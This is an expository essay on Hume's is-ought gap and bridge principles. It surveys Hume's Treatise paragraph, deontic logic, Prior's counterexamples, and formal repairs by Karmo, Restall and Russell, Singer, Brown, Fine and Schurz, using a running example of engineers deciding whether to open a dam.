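# Bridge principles and the is-ought gap: from descriptive models to norms of action

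## Hume's question and what a bridge principle does

The is-ought problem is the question of whether a conclusion about what ought to be done can follow from premises that are only about what is the case. The Scottish philosopher David Hume raised it in a single paragraph of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), and it is now a standard topic in ethics, logic and the theory of what moral words mean. It also arises in practice when people use weather forecasts, medical prognoses and engineering models to decide what to do. These describe what will happen, and what would happen if people acted in certain ways, but a decision about what to do requires a further step. A bridge principle is a general statement or rule that would justify that step.

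Suppose that a model predicts that a river will flood a town unless the operators of a dam open its gates. An engineer reads the prediction and makes the following argument:

- The town will flood unless the operators open the dam.
- Therefore the operators ought to open the dam.

The premise doesn't say whether a flooded town is a bad thing or whether anyone has a duty to prevent one, though most people would accept the argument without noticing this gap. A farmer downstream, whose fields the released water will cover, can accept every figure in the model and still reject the conclusion. The engineer has left out a premise such as "whenever a town will flood unless someone takes a certain step, that person ought to take it." This is a bridge principle, and adding it makes the conclusion follow. As stated, it is probably false, because the step might flood a larger town, and a careful engineer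 would qualify it. Still, the argument needs some premise of this kind. A different one, such as "nobody ought to put water on another person's land without consent," would lead from the same prediction to the opposite advice.

A descriptive sentence is a claim only about how things are, were, will be or could be. The river model's output is all descriptive, including the conditional sentences about what would happen if the gates stayed shut. A normative sentence is a claim about what ought to be, or about what is permissible or forbidden. A mixed sentence has parts of both kinds, such as "it is raining or you ought to leave". The engineer's bridge principle is mixed because it has a descriptive condition and a normative consequence, so an argument that uses it as a premise no longer has only descriptive premises.

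### What Hume wrote, and what he may have meant

Hume's paragraph closes a section of the *Treatise* (Book 3, Part 1, Section 1) in which he argues that people do not discover right and wrong by reasoning. He holds that reasoning either compares ideas or establishes matters of fact, and he cannot find morality in either. He claims that when a sapling overtops and destroys the oak that dropped its seed, every relation between a murderer and a murdered parent is present, yet nobody blames the sapling. He also argues that if you examine a wilful murder for the fact that makes it vicious, you will find passions, motives and thoughts, but you will not find the vice until you attend to your own feeling of disapproval.

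Hume then observes that the moral systems he has read use "is" and "is not" for a while, in sentences about God or human affairs, until suddenly every sentence has an "ought" or an "ought not". The writers do not explain the change, and to Hume it "seems altogether inconceivable, how this new relation can be a deduction from others".

Hume may not have meant to deny anything. On one reading, he was only asking for an explanation, which he believed he could supply himself. Hsueh Qu, in *Laying Down Hume's Law*, traces this reading to a 1959 article by the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre and lays out the evidence for it before rejecting it. The evidence includes Hume's cautious wording, since he writes only that the deduction "seems" inconceivable. He also moves from facts to evaluations elsewhere without apparent unease. For example, he holds that the "monkish virtues" of fasting, celibacy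 and self-denial are vices because they are harmful and disagreeable to the people who have them and to others.

Qu is not persuaded by either point. Hume issues the same polite challenge to anyone who thinks that reason can justify induction (the expectation that the unobserved will resemble the observed), and there he plainly believes that nobody can meet it. As for the monkish virtues, Qu argues that Hume relies on a further premise that whatever qualities are harmful and disagreeable to their possessor and to others are vices. Hume states the matching principle about virtues just before. Like the completed argument about the dam, this argument uses a fact and a bridge principle to reach an evaluation, so it does not argue from facts alone. One could try to derive the bridge principle from facts about how people use the word "vice", but Qu replies that this would require another moral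 premise, that people's usage generally gets morality right. He concedes that the chain has to stop at some point at a moral claim that rests on nothing further.

According to *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the dominant twentieth-century reading takes Hume to deny that anyone can validly infer an evaluative conclusion from purely factual premises. R. M. Hare and others call that thesis Hume's law. Charles Pigden defends a strictly logical version of the reading in *Hume on Motivation and Virtue*. He notes that Hume writes here of the "copulation" of propositions, alluding to the copula, a technical term in the logic of the day. Logicians then commonly held that the premises of a valid argument already contain its conclusion. On that view, an argument is invalid if "ought" first appears in the conclusion. In *Hume on Is and Ought*, Pigden explains the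 role of Hume's paragraph in the book. Someone could demonstrate a moral truth either by showing it to be self-evident or by deducing it from self-evident truths of another kind. Hume thought he had already ruled out self-evidence, and the paragraph rules out deduction.

Qu finds this too weak. In the eighteenth century "deduction" ordinarily meant argument of any sort, and Hume himself writes of deducing general maxims from particular instances, which is induction. Hume also wants to conclude that reason does not perceive the difference between virtue and vice. Since reason for him includes probable reasoning as well as strict proof, a ban on logical deduction alone would not establish that conclusion. Pigden had argued that a merely probable inference from "is" to "ought" would not have struck Hume as inconceivable. Qu replies that even a probable inference is inconceivable when the premise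 is of the wrong sort, as when someone infers that Jill is a doctor from the premise that two and two make four. Qu seems to be right about Hume's vocabulary, but his reading includes Pigden's, since a ban on every legitimate inference also bans logical ones.

Some readers think Hume makes a still stronger claim in the paragraph, that no link of meaning connects "is" with "ought", so not even definitions would help. Pigden, in *On the Triviality of Hume's Law*, thinks this reading is plainly wrong, because Hume defines virtue by a spectator's approval, which is such a link. Qu doubts that Hume intended this definition to fix what the word "virtue" means. If Qu is right, the argument against the reading is less decisive than Pigden supposes.

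Whichever reading is right, present-day philosophers may not be able to use Hume's own reasons. Millgram (1997), in *Hume on Practical Reasoning (Treatise 463-469)*, reconstructs the arguments that lead up to the paragraph and finds that they depend on a theory of thought. On that theory, an idea is like a picture of whatever both caused it and resembles it, and deduction consists in comparing such pictures. Nothing in a murder resembles the felt repugnance in the idea of vice, so the idea must get its content from the observer's feeling. Philosophers no longer hold this theory of content. If they accepted Hume's law because of arguments that depend on it, Millgram suggests, they may have to reconsider who bears the burden of proof. That seems fair, and it is a good reason to ask what can be established about the gap without Hume's arguments, which requires a logic in which "ought" has a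 definite place.

### Obligation and possible worlds

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission. It developed in the 1950s by analogy with the logic of necessity, in which, for any sentence p, □p means "it is necessary that p" and ◇p means "it is possible that p". A possible world is a complete way things could be, and the actual world is one of them. In the simplest case, □p is true when p holds in every possible world, and ◇p is true when p holds in at least one. Each operator can be defined in terms of the other. If ¬ means "not", ◇p is equivalent to ¬□¬p, because something is possible exactly when its negation is not necessary.

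Op, "it is obligatory that p", and Pp, "it is permitted that p", work much like necessity and possibility, and Pp is equivalent to ¬O¬p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) compares the two pairs and shows one large difference. Whatever is necessary is true, but what is obligatory may not be, because people violate their obligations, and impermissible things happen all the time. Op therefore means that p holds in every acceptable world, rather than in every possible world.

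Each world has a set of worlds that are acceptable from its standpoint, which are those where everything obligatory in the first world holds. According to the earlier version of the encyclopedia's *Deontic Logic*, p is obligatory from the standpoint of a given world if it holds in all the acceptable worlds, permissible if it holds in some, and impermissible if it holds in none. Every world must have at least one acceptable world. The actual world need not be acceptable from its own standpoint, so the theory allows for wrongdoing.

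Standard deontic logic, the system that most later work either builds on or attacks, adds the following to ordinary propositional logic (the arrow → is for "if … then"):

| Principle | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution | O(p → q) → (Op → Oq) | If it ought to be that q holds if p does, and p ought to hold, then q ought to hold. |
| No conflicts | Op → ¬O¬p | If p is obligatory, its opposite is not. |
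| Logical truths are obligatory | if p is a theorem, so is Op | Whatever logic alone can prove is obligatory. |

Each of these principles follows from treating what is obligatory as what holds in every acceptable world. Distribution holds because if the gates open in every acceptable world, and in each of those worlds the sirens sound if the gates open, then the sirens sound in every acceptable world. The ban on conflicts follows from the condition that there is at least one acceptable world. If both p and ¬p were obligatory, both would be true in that world, which is impossible. A logical truth is obligatory because it holds in every world, including all the acceptable ones.

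People who believe in genuine moral dilemmas reject the ban on conflicting obligations. The rule that logical truths are obligatory is odd on its face, since it seems to imply that someone has a duty to see to it that the town either floods or does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats this rule largely as a convenience that keeps the system among the well-studied ones. The textbook chapter *Deontic Logic* has a reading that makes the rule sound less strange, in which Op means that p follows from what the norms in force require. Logical truths then qualify automatically, because they follow from anything. Pigden objects to the rule because he believes that nothing is obligatory, and so cannot agree that logical truths are. He also suspects that the rule hides a substantive moral assumption in a logic that should be neutral.

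Together, the principles also imply that whatever follows logically from something obligatory is itself obligatory. If logic alone can prove p → q, then O(p → q) is a theorem by the rule about logical truths, and so is Op → Oq by distribution. For example, if the operators ought to open the dam, then they ought to open it or blow it up. This sounds wrong to many people, but it is harmless enough within the theory, because in every acceptable world the operators satisfy the second obligation by opening the dam.

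The system lacks a connection between what is the case and what ought to be, and this matters most for Hume's question. In the axioms for distribution and for the absence of conflict, every letter stands under an O, so neither axiom provides that connection. The picture of worlds lacks it too. The river model sorts worlds into those that could come about and those that could not, and in every world it allows, either the gates open or the town floods. It does not sort worlds into acceptable and unacceptable ones. One can change what the operators ought to do by redrawing the set of acceptable worlds, without changing any fact in any world.

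To reach a conclusion about the gates, the engineer has to do some of this second sorting, for instance by ruling out every world in which the town floods; the farmer rules out different worlds. If the acceptable worlds are all among those the model allows, the gates open in every world the engineer has left, and "the operators ought to open the dam" is true. This condition is itself a small claim about how obligation relates to possibility.

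### Hedgehogs, bachelors and water

Pigden cautions against concluding from the gap that moral facts are very peculiar or don't exist. He separates three theses that people confuse under the name "the autonomy of ethics".

Logical autonomy is the thesis that no moral conclusion follows from non-moral premises by logic alone. A conclusion follows by logic alone only if no reinterpretation of the non-logical words could make the premises true and the conclusion false. By this standard, even "Fritz is a bachelor, so Fritz has no wife" is invalid, because it has the same form as "Obama is a Democrat, so Obama has no trousers". Adding the premise that no bachelor has a wife makes the Fritz argument valid. That premise is analytic, meaning that it is true in virtue of what its words mean.

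Semantic autonomy is the thesis that moral words have no non-moral synonyms and that no analytic bridge principles connect the moral with the non-moral, so nobody can use either to repair a moral argument. Ontological autonomy is a thesis about the world rather than language. It is the claim that moral judgements can be true only if special moral facts or properties, over and above the natural ones, make them true.

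Pigden's favourite comparison, with hedgehogs, shows how little follows from the logical thesis. Deduction cannot introduce a non-logical word that the premises lack, so no one can deduce a conclusion about hedgehogs by logic alone from premises that do not contain the word "hedgehog", even if they describe the habits of *Erinaceus europaeus* in detail. (Arthur Prior's counterexamples show that this claim needs careful wording, for "hedgehog" as much as for "ought".) On Pigden's account, "hedgehog" and "*Erinaceus europaeus*" are synonyms, so logical autonomy holds for hedgehogs while semantic autonomy fails. Nobody concludes from this logical autonomy that a deep divide separates hedgehogs from other animals.

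The step from semantic to ontological autonomy fails for another reason. Water is H₂O, but "water" and "H₂O" do not have the same meaning. If they did, people could have found out what water is made of by reflecting on their own concepts, without a scientific discovery. Similarly, "good" might pick out a natural property even if it has no synonym in the vocabulary of natural science. The reverse implications are easier to defend. If even definitions cannot get someone from "is" to "ought", then logic without definitions cannot either.

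The comparison also weakens a popular argument that moral judgements express feelings or prescribe actions rather than state facts. Supporters argue that this would best explain why nobody can deduce moral judgements from facts. Pigden's simpler explanation is that deduction never introduces new subject matter, moral or otherwise. His answer is convincing if, as he assumes, "ought" is an ordinary word like "hedgehog", whose interpretation may vary. In deontic logic, however, O is a logical symbol with its own axioms, so anyone who treats "ought" that way needs a different proof that the gap exists.

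The three theses bear on where the engineer at the dam might find the missing premise. If semantic autonomy is false, the premise might be true by virtue of meaning, like "all bachelors are unmarried." If ontological autonomy is false, someone might discover the premise, as chemists discovered what water is. Logical autonomy shows only that the argument as given needs another premise.

That is a fact about arguments, and a person or machine that turns predictions into recommendations need not be producing arguments. Whether a system that recommends actions must contain a bridge principle is therefore a separate question. If it must, Hume's treatment of induction suggests that it could do so without anyone having stated the principle. In his view, everyone who draws conclusions from experience relies on the principle that the unobserved will resemble the observed, and Qu remarks that they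 can do so without making it explicit. The engineer may rely on the premise about towns and floods in the same way, and we would then need to know what counts as having that premise for someone who has never put it into words.

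## Prior's counterexamples and the attempts to state the gap exactly

Arthur Prior's *The Autonomy of Ethics* (1960) showed that Hume's law is false in its simplest form, because some valid arguments have purely descriptive premises and a normative conclusion. Philosophers have been trying ever since to find a version that is true and still worth having. Many of them write "ethical" or "moral" instead of "normative", but the difference rarely affects the logic.

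### Prior's dilemma

Prior gave several valid arguments of the kind that the thesis rules out. Singer (2015), in *Mind the Is-Ought Gap*, restates three of them:

- Tea-drinking is common in England. Therefore, either it is common there or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.
- There is no man over 20 feet high. Therefore, there is no man over 20 feet high who ought to sit in an ordinary chair.
- Undertakers are church officers. Therefore, if church officers ought to be reverent, undertakers ought to be reverent.

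Each premise is descriptive, each conclusion contains an "ought", and no one can consistently accept the premise and deny the conclusion.

The undertaker argument is the closest to real moral reasoning. In his survey *Recent Thought on Is and Ought*, Humberstone (2021) traces the recipe for such arguments to a 1957 paper by David Rynin. One takes an argument that needs a bridge principle and moves the principle from the premises into the conclusion, after the word "if". The engineer's argument about the dam then becomes: "The town will flood unless the operators open the dam. Therefore, if people ought to take any step without which a town will flood, the operators ought to open the dam." The farmer downstream can accept this argument because it commits nobody to the bridge principle. Such conclusions can still matter to people. In an example from Frank Jackson, Jane has serious doubts about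 abortion but has paid for a friend's. She infers that if anyone who has paid for an abortion has done something wrong, then so has she, and the inference worries her a great deal.

Prior anticipated the objection that the sentence about tea and New Zealanders is not really ethical. He replied that the same sentence also follows from the premises that anyone who does what is not common in England ought to be shot and that all New Zealanders drink tea. He thought nobody who first met the sentence as the conclusion of that argument would deny that it is ethical.

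Prior also had a general argument that does not depend on anyone's reaction to the examples. Let E be a plainly ethical sentence, such as "all New Zealanders ought to be shot". Let F be a plainly factual sentence whose negation is also factual, such as "tea-drinking is common in England". Suppose every sentence is either ethical or non-ethical, and consider "E or F".

- If "E or F" is ethical, an ethical conclusion follows from a factual premise, because F entails "E or F". Logicians call this inference addition.
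- If "E or F" is non-ethical, an ethical conclusion follows from two non-ethical premises, because "E or F" and "not F" together entail E. Logicians call this inference disjunctive syllogism.

So however one classifies "E or F", a valid inference crosses the gap.

Humberstone proves a version of this result with explicit assumptions. Suppose a set of sentences contains F and "not F", along with whatever follows from any consistent selection of its members. The set must contain "E or F", which follows from F by addition. If E and F are logically independent, the set must also contain E, which follows from "E or F" and "not F" by disjunctive syllogism. So any such set that contains the factual sentences also contains normative ones.

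A few logicians respond by giving up one of the inferences. Edwin Mares questions disjunctive syllogism, and Jc Beall questions addition. People use both inferences constantly, so either is a lot to give up to save Hume's law, and most philosophers have looked for a better statement of the law instead.

Bridge principles have the same form as "E or F". If "if … then" is read as in classical logic, "if the river is rising, the operators ought to open the dam" is equivalent to "the river is not rising, or the operators ought to open the dam". A theory of which side of the gap "E or F" falls on therefore also applies to the engineer's missing premise.

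### Karmo: the facts decide what is ethical

Toomas Karmo proposed in 1988 that "E or F" has no fixed classification, because whether a sentence is ethical can depend on what the world is like. On his account, a possible world determines whether each plainly factual sentence is true, and an ethical standard does the same for each plainly ethical one. Karmo suggests thinking of a standard, in simple terms, as a choice of which worlds are ideal. Every sentence is true or false relative to both a world and a standard. A sentence is ethical in a given world if, in that world, it is true by one standard and false by another.

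If tea-drinking is common in England, then "tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot" is true by every standard, so it is not ethical. In a world where the English drink only coffee, its truth depends on what ought to happen to New Zealanders, so it is ethical there. Addition can therefore yield an ethical conclusion only in a world where its premise is false. The premises of the disjunctive syllogism are all true only in a world where tea-drinking is not common, and in that world the disjunctive premise is already ethical.

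Karmo showed that this holds for all arguments. If an argument is sound, meaning that it is valid and its premises are true, and its conclusion is ethical, then at least one of its premises is ethical. Suppose the premises are true in some world and none of them is ethical there. They are then true in that world by every standard. A valid argument preserves truth for every combination of world and standard, so the conclusion is also true in that world by every standard, and hence is not ethical there. J. M. Shorter had made the central observation in a brief reply to Prior in 1961, though without the definitions.

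This verdict is sensible in the dam example. "If the river is rising, the operators ought to open the dam" is ethical in every world where the river is rising, and the engineer could use it in a sound argument for opening the dam only in those worlds.

Peter Geach had rejected an answer of this kind in 1976. He considered the claim that sodomy is either wrong or illegal in England in a given year. On an account like Karmo's, this claim is not ethical for the last year when sodomy was illegal, but it is ethical for the following year. Geach thought that whether a logical rule applies could not depend on recent Acts of Parliament. Humberstone answers that Karmo's law is about soundness, which depends on such facts anyway.

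A more troublesome example is "some pigs have wings, and all New Zealanders ought to be shot". No pigs have wings, so the sentence is false by every standard, and by Karmo's definition it is not ethical in the actual world. Yet anyone who asserts it takes on an appalling moral commitment. Karmo admitted that this was a drawback, but some drawback of the kind is unavoidable. One would like the negation of an ethical sentence to be ethical, and one would also like any sentence that entails an ethical sentence to be ethical. Humberstone shows that a classification can meet both conditions only if it makes every sentence ethical or none. Suppose that A is ethical, and let B be any sentence at all:

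- "Not A" is ethical, because it is the negation of A.
- "Neither A nor B" is ethical, because it entails "not A".
- "A or B" is ethical, because it is equivalent to the negation of "neither A nor B".
- B is ethical, because it entails "A or B".

Karmo keeps the condition on negation and gives up the condition on entailment.

### Restall and Russell: changing the norms and keeping the facts

In a 2010 paper, Greg Restall and Gillian Russell keep Hume's law as a claim about validity but give up the assumption that every sentence is either descriptive or normative. Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, explains their definitions with a simplified model consisting of a set of worlds. One is the actual world, and some are morally satisfactory (the acceptable worlds of standard deontic logic). A normative translation changes only which worlds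 are satisfactory. A normative extension adds worlds, some of which may be satisfactory.

A sentence is descriptive if no normative translation ever turns it from true to false. A sentence is normative if, in every model where it is true, some translation or extension would make it false. For example, "the gates are open" is descriptive because it is about the actual world, where a translation does not change what happens. "The gates ought to be open" is normative because we can always extend a model by adding a satisfactory world in which they are shut. Translations alone would not be enough, because if the gates are open in every world of a model, they are open in all the satisfactory worlds, whichever those are.

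Hume's law then follows from a theorem about models in general, with the help of a lemma about descriptive sentences. Suppose that some premises stay true whenever one moves from a model to a related model, and that for a certain conclusion there is always some such move that makes it false. Suppose also that the premises are true together in at least one model. If the conclusion is false in that model, it does not follow from the premises. If it is true, one can move to a related model where it is false and the premises are still true, so again it does not follow. The same proof shows that no universal claim follows from claims about particular cases. Adding a black swan to a model can falsify "all swans are white" without falsifying anything about the swans already in it. Restall and Russell also apply the theorem to necessity and to time, so the gap between "is" and "ought" becomes one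 of several barriers, most of them much less controversial. (Vranas shows that the lemma fails once the language can also express necessity.)

On these definitions "E or F" is neither descriptive nor normative, and Prior's dilemma fails because it allows only those two categories. The sentence is not descriptive because a change of norms can make it false when tea-drinking is uncommon and New Zealanders ought to be shot. It is not normative because no change of norms can make it false when tea-drinking is common.

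Vranas objects that the third category contains too much. "Every citizen ought to vote" is a paradigmatic moral sentence, but it amounts to the claim that each person either is not a citizen or ought to vote. If there are no citizens, it is true whatever the norms are. It is therefore not normative by Restall and Russell's definition, and their version of Hume's law does not cover it. The same is true of "No student may cheat." The objection is serious for anyone interested in bridge principles, which are usually general sentences of this form, because the theorem leaves open whether facts could entail them.

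Vranas considers the reply that the law has to omit these sentences because facts do entail them. For example, "no one is a citizen" entails "every citizen ought to vote". He answers that this entailment is vacuous, since the same premise entails that every citizen ought to murder. He would prefer a law on which no non-moral sentence non-vacuously entails a moral one. He recommends the work of Gerhard Schurz, who tests for vacuity by asking whether the entailment still holds when other expressions replace those in the scope of "ought".

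Russell has since proved further barriers. In a 2011 paper on words such as "I" and "now", she divided sentences into constant ones, whose truth does not vary with the context of speech, and indexical ones, which are all the rest. Humberstone points out that because there is no third category, Prior's argument rules out an unconditional barrier. Russell's theorem therefore allows consistent constant premises to entail an indexical conclusion, but only if they also entail its generalisations to other contexts. For instance, "snow is white" entails "snow is white or I am hungry" whoever is speaking. She later proved a more general theorem that yields a version of Hume's law and several other barriers.

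### Singer and Brown: what the premises already contain

Singer thinks it is a mistake to restrict the law to certain forms of words. A law that covered only conclusions in which "ought" governs the whole sentence would omit "either Jane ought to eat tomato soup, or Ange ought to buy garlic bread", which is a substantive claim about what ought to happen. It would also be open to a counterexample that Russell credits to Gideon Rosen. If "to flurg" means to do something that one ought not to do in front of children, then "Lauren is in front of children" entails "Lauren ought not to flurg".

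Singer himself argues that the normative part of Prior's conclusions is irrelevant to anyone who accepts the premises. Someone who believes that tea-drinking is common in England learns nothing about how to treat New Zealanders from the argument about tea. Similarly, no teacher would illustrate the gap with the inference from "abortion kills babies" to "if abortion doesn't kill babies, it is wrong".

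Woods and Maguire (2017), in *Model Theory, Hume's Dictum, and the Priority of Ethical Theory*, set out Singer's formal version of this idea before criticising it. Singer evaluates sentences at pairs of a world and a set of norms. A sentence is norm-invariant if, in each world, it is true under every set of norms or under none. His law is that if consistent, norm-invariant premises entail a conclusion, then the conjunction of the premises and the conclusion is also norm-invariant. In the case of addition, "F, and either E or F" is equivalent to F, so it is norm-invariant as the law requires. Disjunctive syllogism is no counterexample, because its premise "E or F" is not norm-invariant and so the law does not apply.

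Singer seems not to have known Karmo's paper, though his definitions are nearly the same. Humberstone finds it awkward that Singer, unlike Karmo, classifies the conjunction of the premises and the conclusion, when the question was about the conclusion alone. Singer's theorem is also almost trivial, because adding a conclusion to premises that entail it never changes what they rule out. Singer regards classifying them together as an advantage. He takes the idea behind the gap to be that deduction from norm-free premises cannot advance a moral inquiry, and the near-triviality of the theorem gives that idea some support.

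Brown (2015), in *Two Versions of Hume's Law*, finds an ambiguity in the phrase "the premises are not moral". "The pencils are green" is about each pencil, whereas "the pencils are scattered" is about all of them together. Hume's law could likewise apply to arguments in which each premise is non-moral (the distributive reading) or to arguments in which the conjunction of the premises is non-moral (the collective reading). Prior's argument refutes the distributive reading, which Brown thinks is probably what most people have in mind. The collective reading amounts to the principle that any sentence that entails a moral sentence is moral, and Brown argues that this is true.

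On this account "E or F" is non-moral, since the non-moral F entails it. "Not F" is also non-moral, but the two together are moral. Brown compares "you are either a genius or an idiot" with "you are no genius". Neither is offensive alone, but someone who says both has called you an idiot. He argues that a conjunction can have more content than its parts, but not less. Humberstone adds a proof that no argument like Prior's could refute the collective law. One can count a sentence as non-moral exactly when it does not by itself entail any basic moral sentence. A non-moral sentence then never entails a moral one, because it would also entail any basic moral sentence that the moral one entails.

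Oddly, the collective law allows the engineer to reach a moral conclusion from a forecast and a bridge principle that are each non-moral. The forecast, "the river is rising", is non-moral. Brown has to count the bridge principle, "if the river is rising, the operators ought to open the dam", as non-moral too, because it follows from "the river is not rising". The law still holds because the two premises together are moral, but it can no longer be used to show that the bridge principle introduced the norm.

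Brown's account has a similar problem with general norms. If "all Australians are morally depraved" were moral, its conjunction with "no Australians are morally depraved" would be moral too. But that conjunction is equivalent to "there are no Australians", which is not moral. Brown concludes that "all Australians are morally depraved" is not moral either, and that it seems moral because people who say such things normally convey that some Australians exist and are depraved. This may be right about Australians, but it is harder to believe that "every citizen ought to vote" has no moral content.

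### Fine: what would make a sentence true

In his 2018 account, Kit Fine works with states, the particular conditions that would make a proposition true, instead of evaluating sentences at whole worlds. A descriptive state has no normative parts, though a normative state may have descriptive ones. A proposition is descriptive if all the states that would make it true are descriptive, and normative if at least one is normative.

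"E or F" is therefore normative, and addition does lead from a descriptive proposition to a normative one. Fine responds by removing from the normative proposition every normative state that would make it true, which leaves its descriptive core. According to Humberstone, Fine considers five formulations of the law. In the third, a descriptive proposition entails a normative one only if either it also entails the normative proposition's descriptive core or the normative proposition is necessary. The descriptive core of "E or F" is F, which F entails, so addition complies with this formulation.

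Unusually, in this theory one proposition can be descriptive and another normative even though they are logically equivalent. The philosopher John Searle argued that a person who utters a promise to pay five dollars is thereby obliged to pay, because of what promising is. If so, "he promised" is equivalent to "he promised and he ought to pay". Fine can still call the former descriptive and the latter normative, so Searle's argument is an inference from facts to a norm, as Searle intended. A drawback of distinguishing propositions this finely is that P can be a different proposition from "P and P". Humberstone notes that Fine himself regards parts of the account as provisional.

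### Whether the definitions assume the answer

Woods and Maguire use Searle's argument to object to definitions like Singer's. If Searle is right about promising, no possible combination of world and norms contains the promise without the obligation. In a world where the man makes his promise, "he promised" is then true only under norms that require him to pay. The sentence is therefore not norm-invariant and counts as ethical. By Singer's definitions, then, Searle's derivation has an ethical premise and complies with Hume's law, which he meant it to refute.

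Woods and Maguire also parody Singer's theorem. They pair each world with an octopus and use the name "Octo" for whichever octopus is in the pair. One can then prove that premises whose truth does not depend on the choice of octopus have no consequences that add such dependence. Nobody learns anything about octopuses from this, and Woods and Maguire think Singer's theorem is just as uninformative about ethics until someone shows that norm-invariance is the right account of the descriptive. To show that, one has to decide which combinations of facts and norms are possible, and so whether, for example, it is a conceptual truth that whatever is permissible is possible, or that pain is somewhat bad. They argue that these are questions for ethics, metaethics and linguistics, and that model theory cannot answer them neutrally. They make the same complaint about Restall and Russell.

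Humberstone replies that the theorems are meant to explain to someone already sympathetic to Hume's law why it holds, and that no one should expect them to convert a doubter. This is a reasonable defence, but it concedes most of what Woods and Maguire claim. The theorems show that if norms can vary while the facts stay fixed, facts alone never settle a question that depends on the norms. Searle denies that norms can always vary in this way, and the theorems give him no reason to change his mind.

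In *Reply to Critics*, Maitzen argues against the idea that a sentence's classification could depend on other facts. If it did, he points out, we might never be able to classify "Goldbach's Conjecture is true, or meat-eating is immoral", because we may never know whether the conjecture (an unproved claim about prime numbers) is true. He accuses Schurz and Charles Pigden of begging the question by letting a sentence's classification depend on its role in the argument under dispute. He therefore thinks it is unimpressive that they find no arguments that cross the gap.

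Maitzen counts a proposition as moral only if it entails that at least one thing has some specific moral property. By this test, a disjunction of a moral and a non-moral sentence is always non-moral, so disjunctive syllogism can lead from non-moral premises to a moral conclusion, and Hume's law is false. He offers an argument that he considers sound as well as valid: some ethical sentences are true; either no ethical sentence is true or torturing babies just for fun is morally wrong; therefore torturing babies just for fun is morally wrong. He accepts some awkward consequences of the test, such as that "slavery is unjust or nothing is unjust" is non-moral. To count "every citizen ought to vote" as moral, he has to appeal to complex types of action, which Pigden calls "a desperate remedy".

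The example about Goldbach's Conjecture is weaker than it looks. As Humberstone observes, the conjecture is necessarily true if it is true, so the classification of that sentence would not vary from world to world. The only difficulty is that we do not know whether the conjecture is true, and we often do not know whether an argument is sound either. The charge of begging the question is stronger, but it does not apply to Karmo, whose definition refers to the world and the ethical standards, not to the argument. In the torture example, a person who accepts that some ethical sentences are true has no evident reason to believe Maitzen's disjunction except that torturing babies is wrong. The argument is valid, but it would not help anyone who was unsure of its conclusion.

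### What the repairs have in common

Humberstone thinks that many of these responses compete "for our attention rather than for our assent", because they are compatible once one allows for differences of terminology. For example, "E or F" can be non-moral in Brown's sense, neither descriptive nor normative in Restall and Russell's, and ethical in Karmo's sense in some worlds but not in others. Humberstone also shows how close Karmo's account is to Restall and Russell's. Restall and Russell classify a sentence by its behaviour in all models. Now take only the model with the actual facts and the correct norms. A sentence is ethical in the actual world by Karmo's definition exactly when a change of norms alone would change its truth value in that model.

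Karmo, Restall and Russell, Singer, Brown and Fine all accept that Prior's inferences are valid, and they agree in substance about why the inferences are harmless. Addition gives no guidance to a person who accepts its premise, and disjunctive syllogism gives guidance only to a person whose premises, taken together, already contained it. An engineer might infer from the forecast that if people ought to prevent floods, the operators ought to open the dam. The engineer has made no mistake, but still has no reason to open it. Karmo, Singer, and Restall and Russell also let the norms vary freely while the facts stay the same. An axiom linking what is the case to what is obligatory would rule out some of those variations.

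## Schurz's theorem on logics that combine necessity and obligation

The engineer's forecast is about what can and cannot happen, so a logic that represents the engineer's argument needs operators for necessity and possibility as well as for obligation. Logicians call such a system an alethic-deontic logic. Schurz studied very broad classes of these logics in *The Is-Ought Problem* (1997). He found that they contain valid inferences from "is" to "ought", but that the "ought" in the conclusion is always irrelevant in a precise sense, unless the logic has axioms that link what is the case to what ought to be.

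### Combining two logics

An alethic-deontic logic combines a list of axioms for □ with a list for O. The first might include □A → A (whatever is necessary is true), and the second might be the axioms of standard deontic logic. Each axiom is a scheme, a pattern whose capital letters stand for any sentence. Because the combined language allows one operator to occur inside the other, □Op → Op ("if it is necessary that p is obligatory, then p is obligatory") is an instance of the necessity axiom □A → A. The theorems are all the sentences provable from the two lists together.

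In terms of possible worlds, the combined logic has one set of worlds and two relations between them. The first determines which worlds are possible from a given world, and so what is necessary there, while the second determines which are acceptable from it, and so what is obligatory there. Nothing so far connects the two relations, so a world in which the river never rose can be acceptable even though the river model rules it out.

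A further axiom, such as OA → ◇A (ought implies can), can connect necessity and obligation. In his reply to Schurz, Pigden defines a bridge axiom as a scheme in which at least one letter occurs both inside and outside the scope of O. OA → ◇A meets this definition because A is in the scope of O before the arrow but not after it. The distribution axiom for O is not a bridge axiom because all its letters are in the scope of O, and □A → A is not one because it does not contain O.

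The premise that the engineer left out is a claim about towns and floods, and the farmer can deny it while reasoning by the same logic as the engineer. But if a bridge principle such as OA → ◇A is an axiom, nobody who uses the logic can deny any of its instances, whatever sentence replaces A. In his book chapter *Weakened Versions of Hume's Thesis in a.d.1-Logics with Bridge Principles*, Schurz (1997) doubts that any such principle is true by virtue of meaning. He therefore also doubts that a system that includes one is a logic in the philosophical sense.

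The definition concerns only the form of a scheme, so it also covers some harmless ones. In OA → (A → OA), for example, A occurs both inside and outside the scope of O, but the scheme is a truth of propositional logic and doesn't connect facts to obligations. The question is therefore whether a logic can be axiomatized without any bridge axioms, not just whether a particular list of its axioms includes one.

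### The Special and the General Hume Thesis

According to the Special Hume Thesis, no purely normative conclusion follows from a consistent set of purely descriptive premises unless the conclusion is a logical truth. A purely descriptive sentence contains no O, and in a purely normative sentence every letter is within the scope of an O. The premises must be consistent because inconsistent premises entail everything, including every norm. The exception for logical truths is necessary because they follow from any premises. In standard deontic logic, one such truth is "the operators do not have both a duty to open the gates and a duty not to open them".

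The Special Thesis does not cover mixed conclusions, such as Prior's sentence about tea and New Zealanders or "if the river is rising, the operators ought to open the dam". Determining whether facts could establish a bridge principle therefore requires a thesis that covers such conclusions.

According to the General Hume Thesis, if a mixed conclusion follows from purely descriptive premises, it still follows when whatever is under its "ought" is replaced with anything else. For example, "p or Oq" follows from p. If p is "the river is rising" and q is "the operators open the dam", the conclusion is that either the river is rising or the operators ought to open the dam. But it also follows from the same premise that either the river is rising or they ought to keep the dam shut, and any other action could take its place. Schurz calls such a conclusion completely ought-irrelevant.

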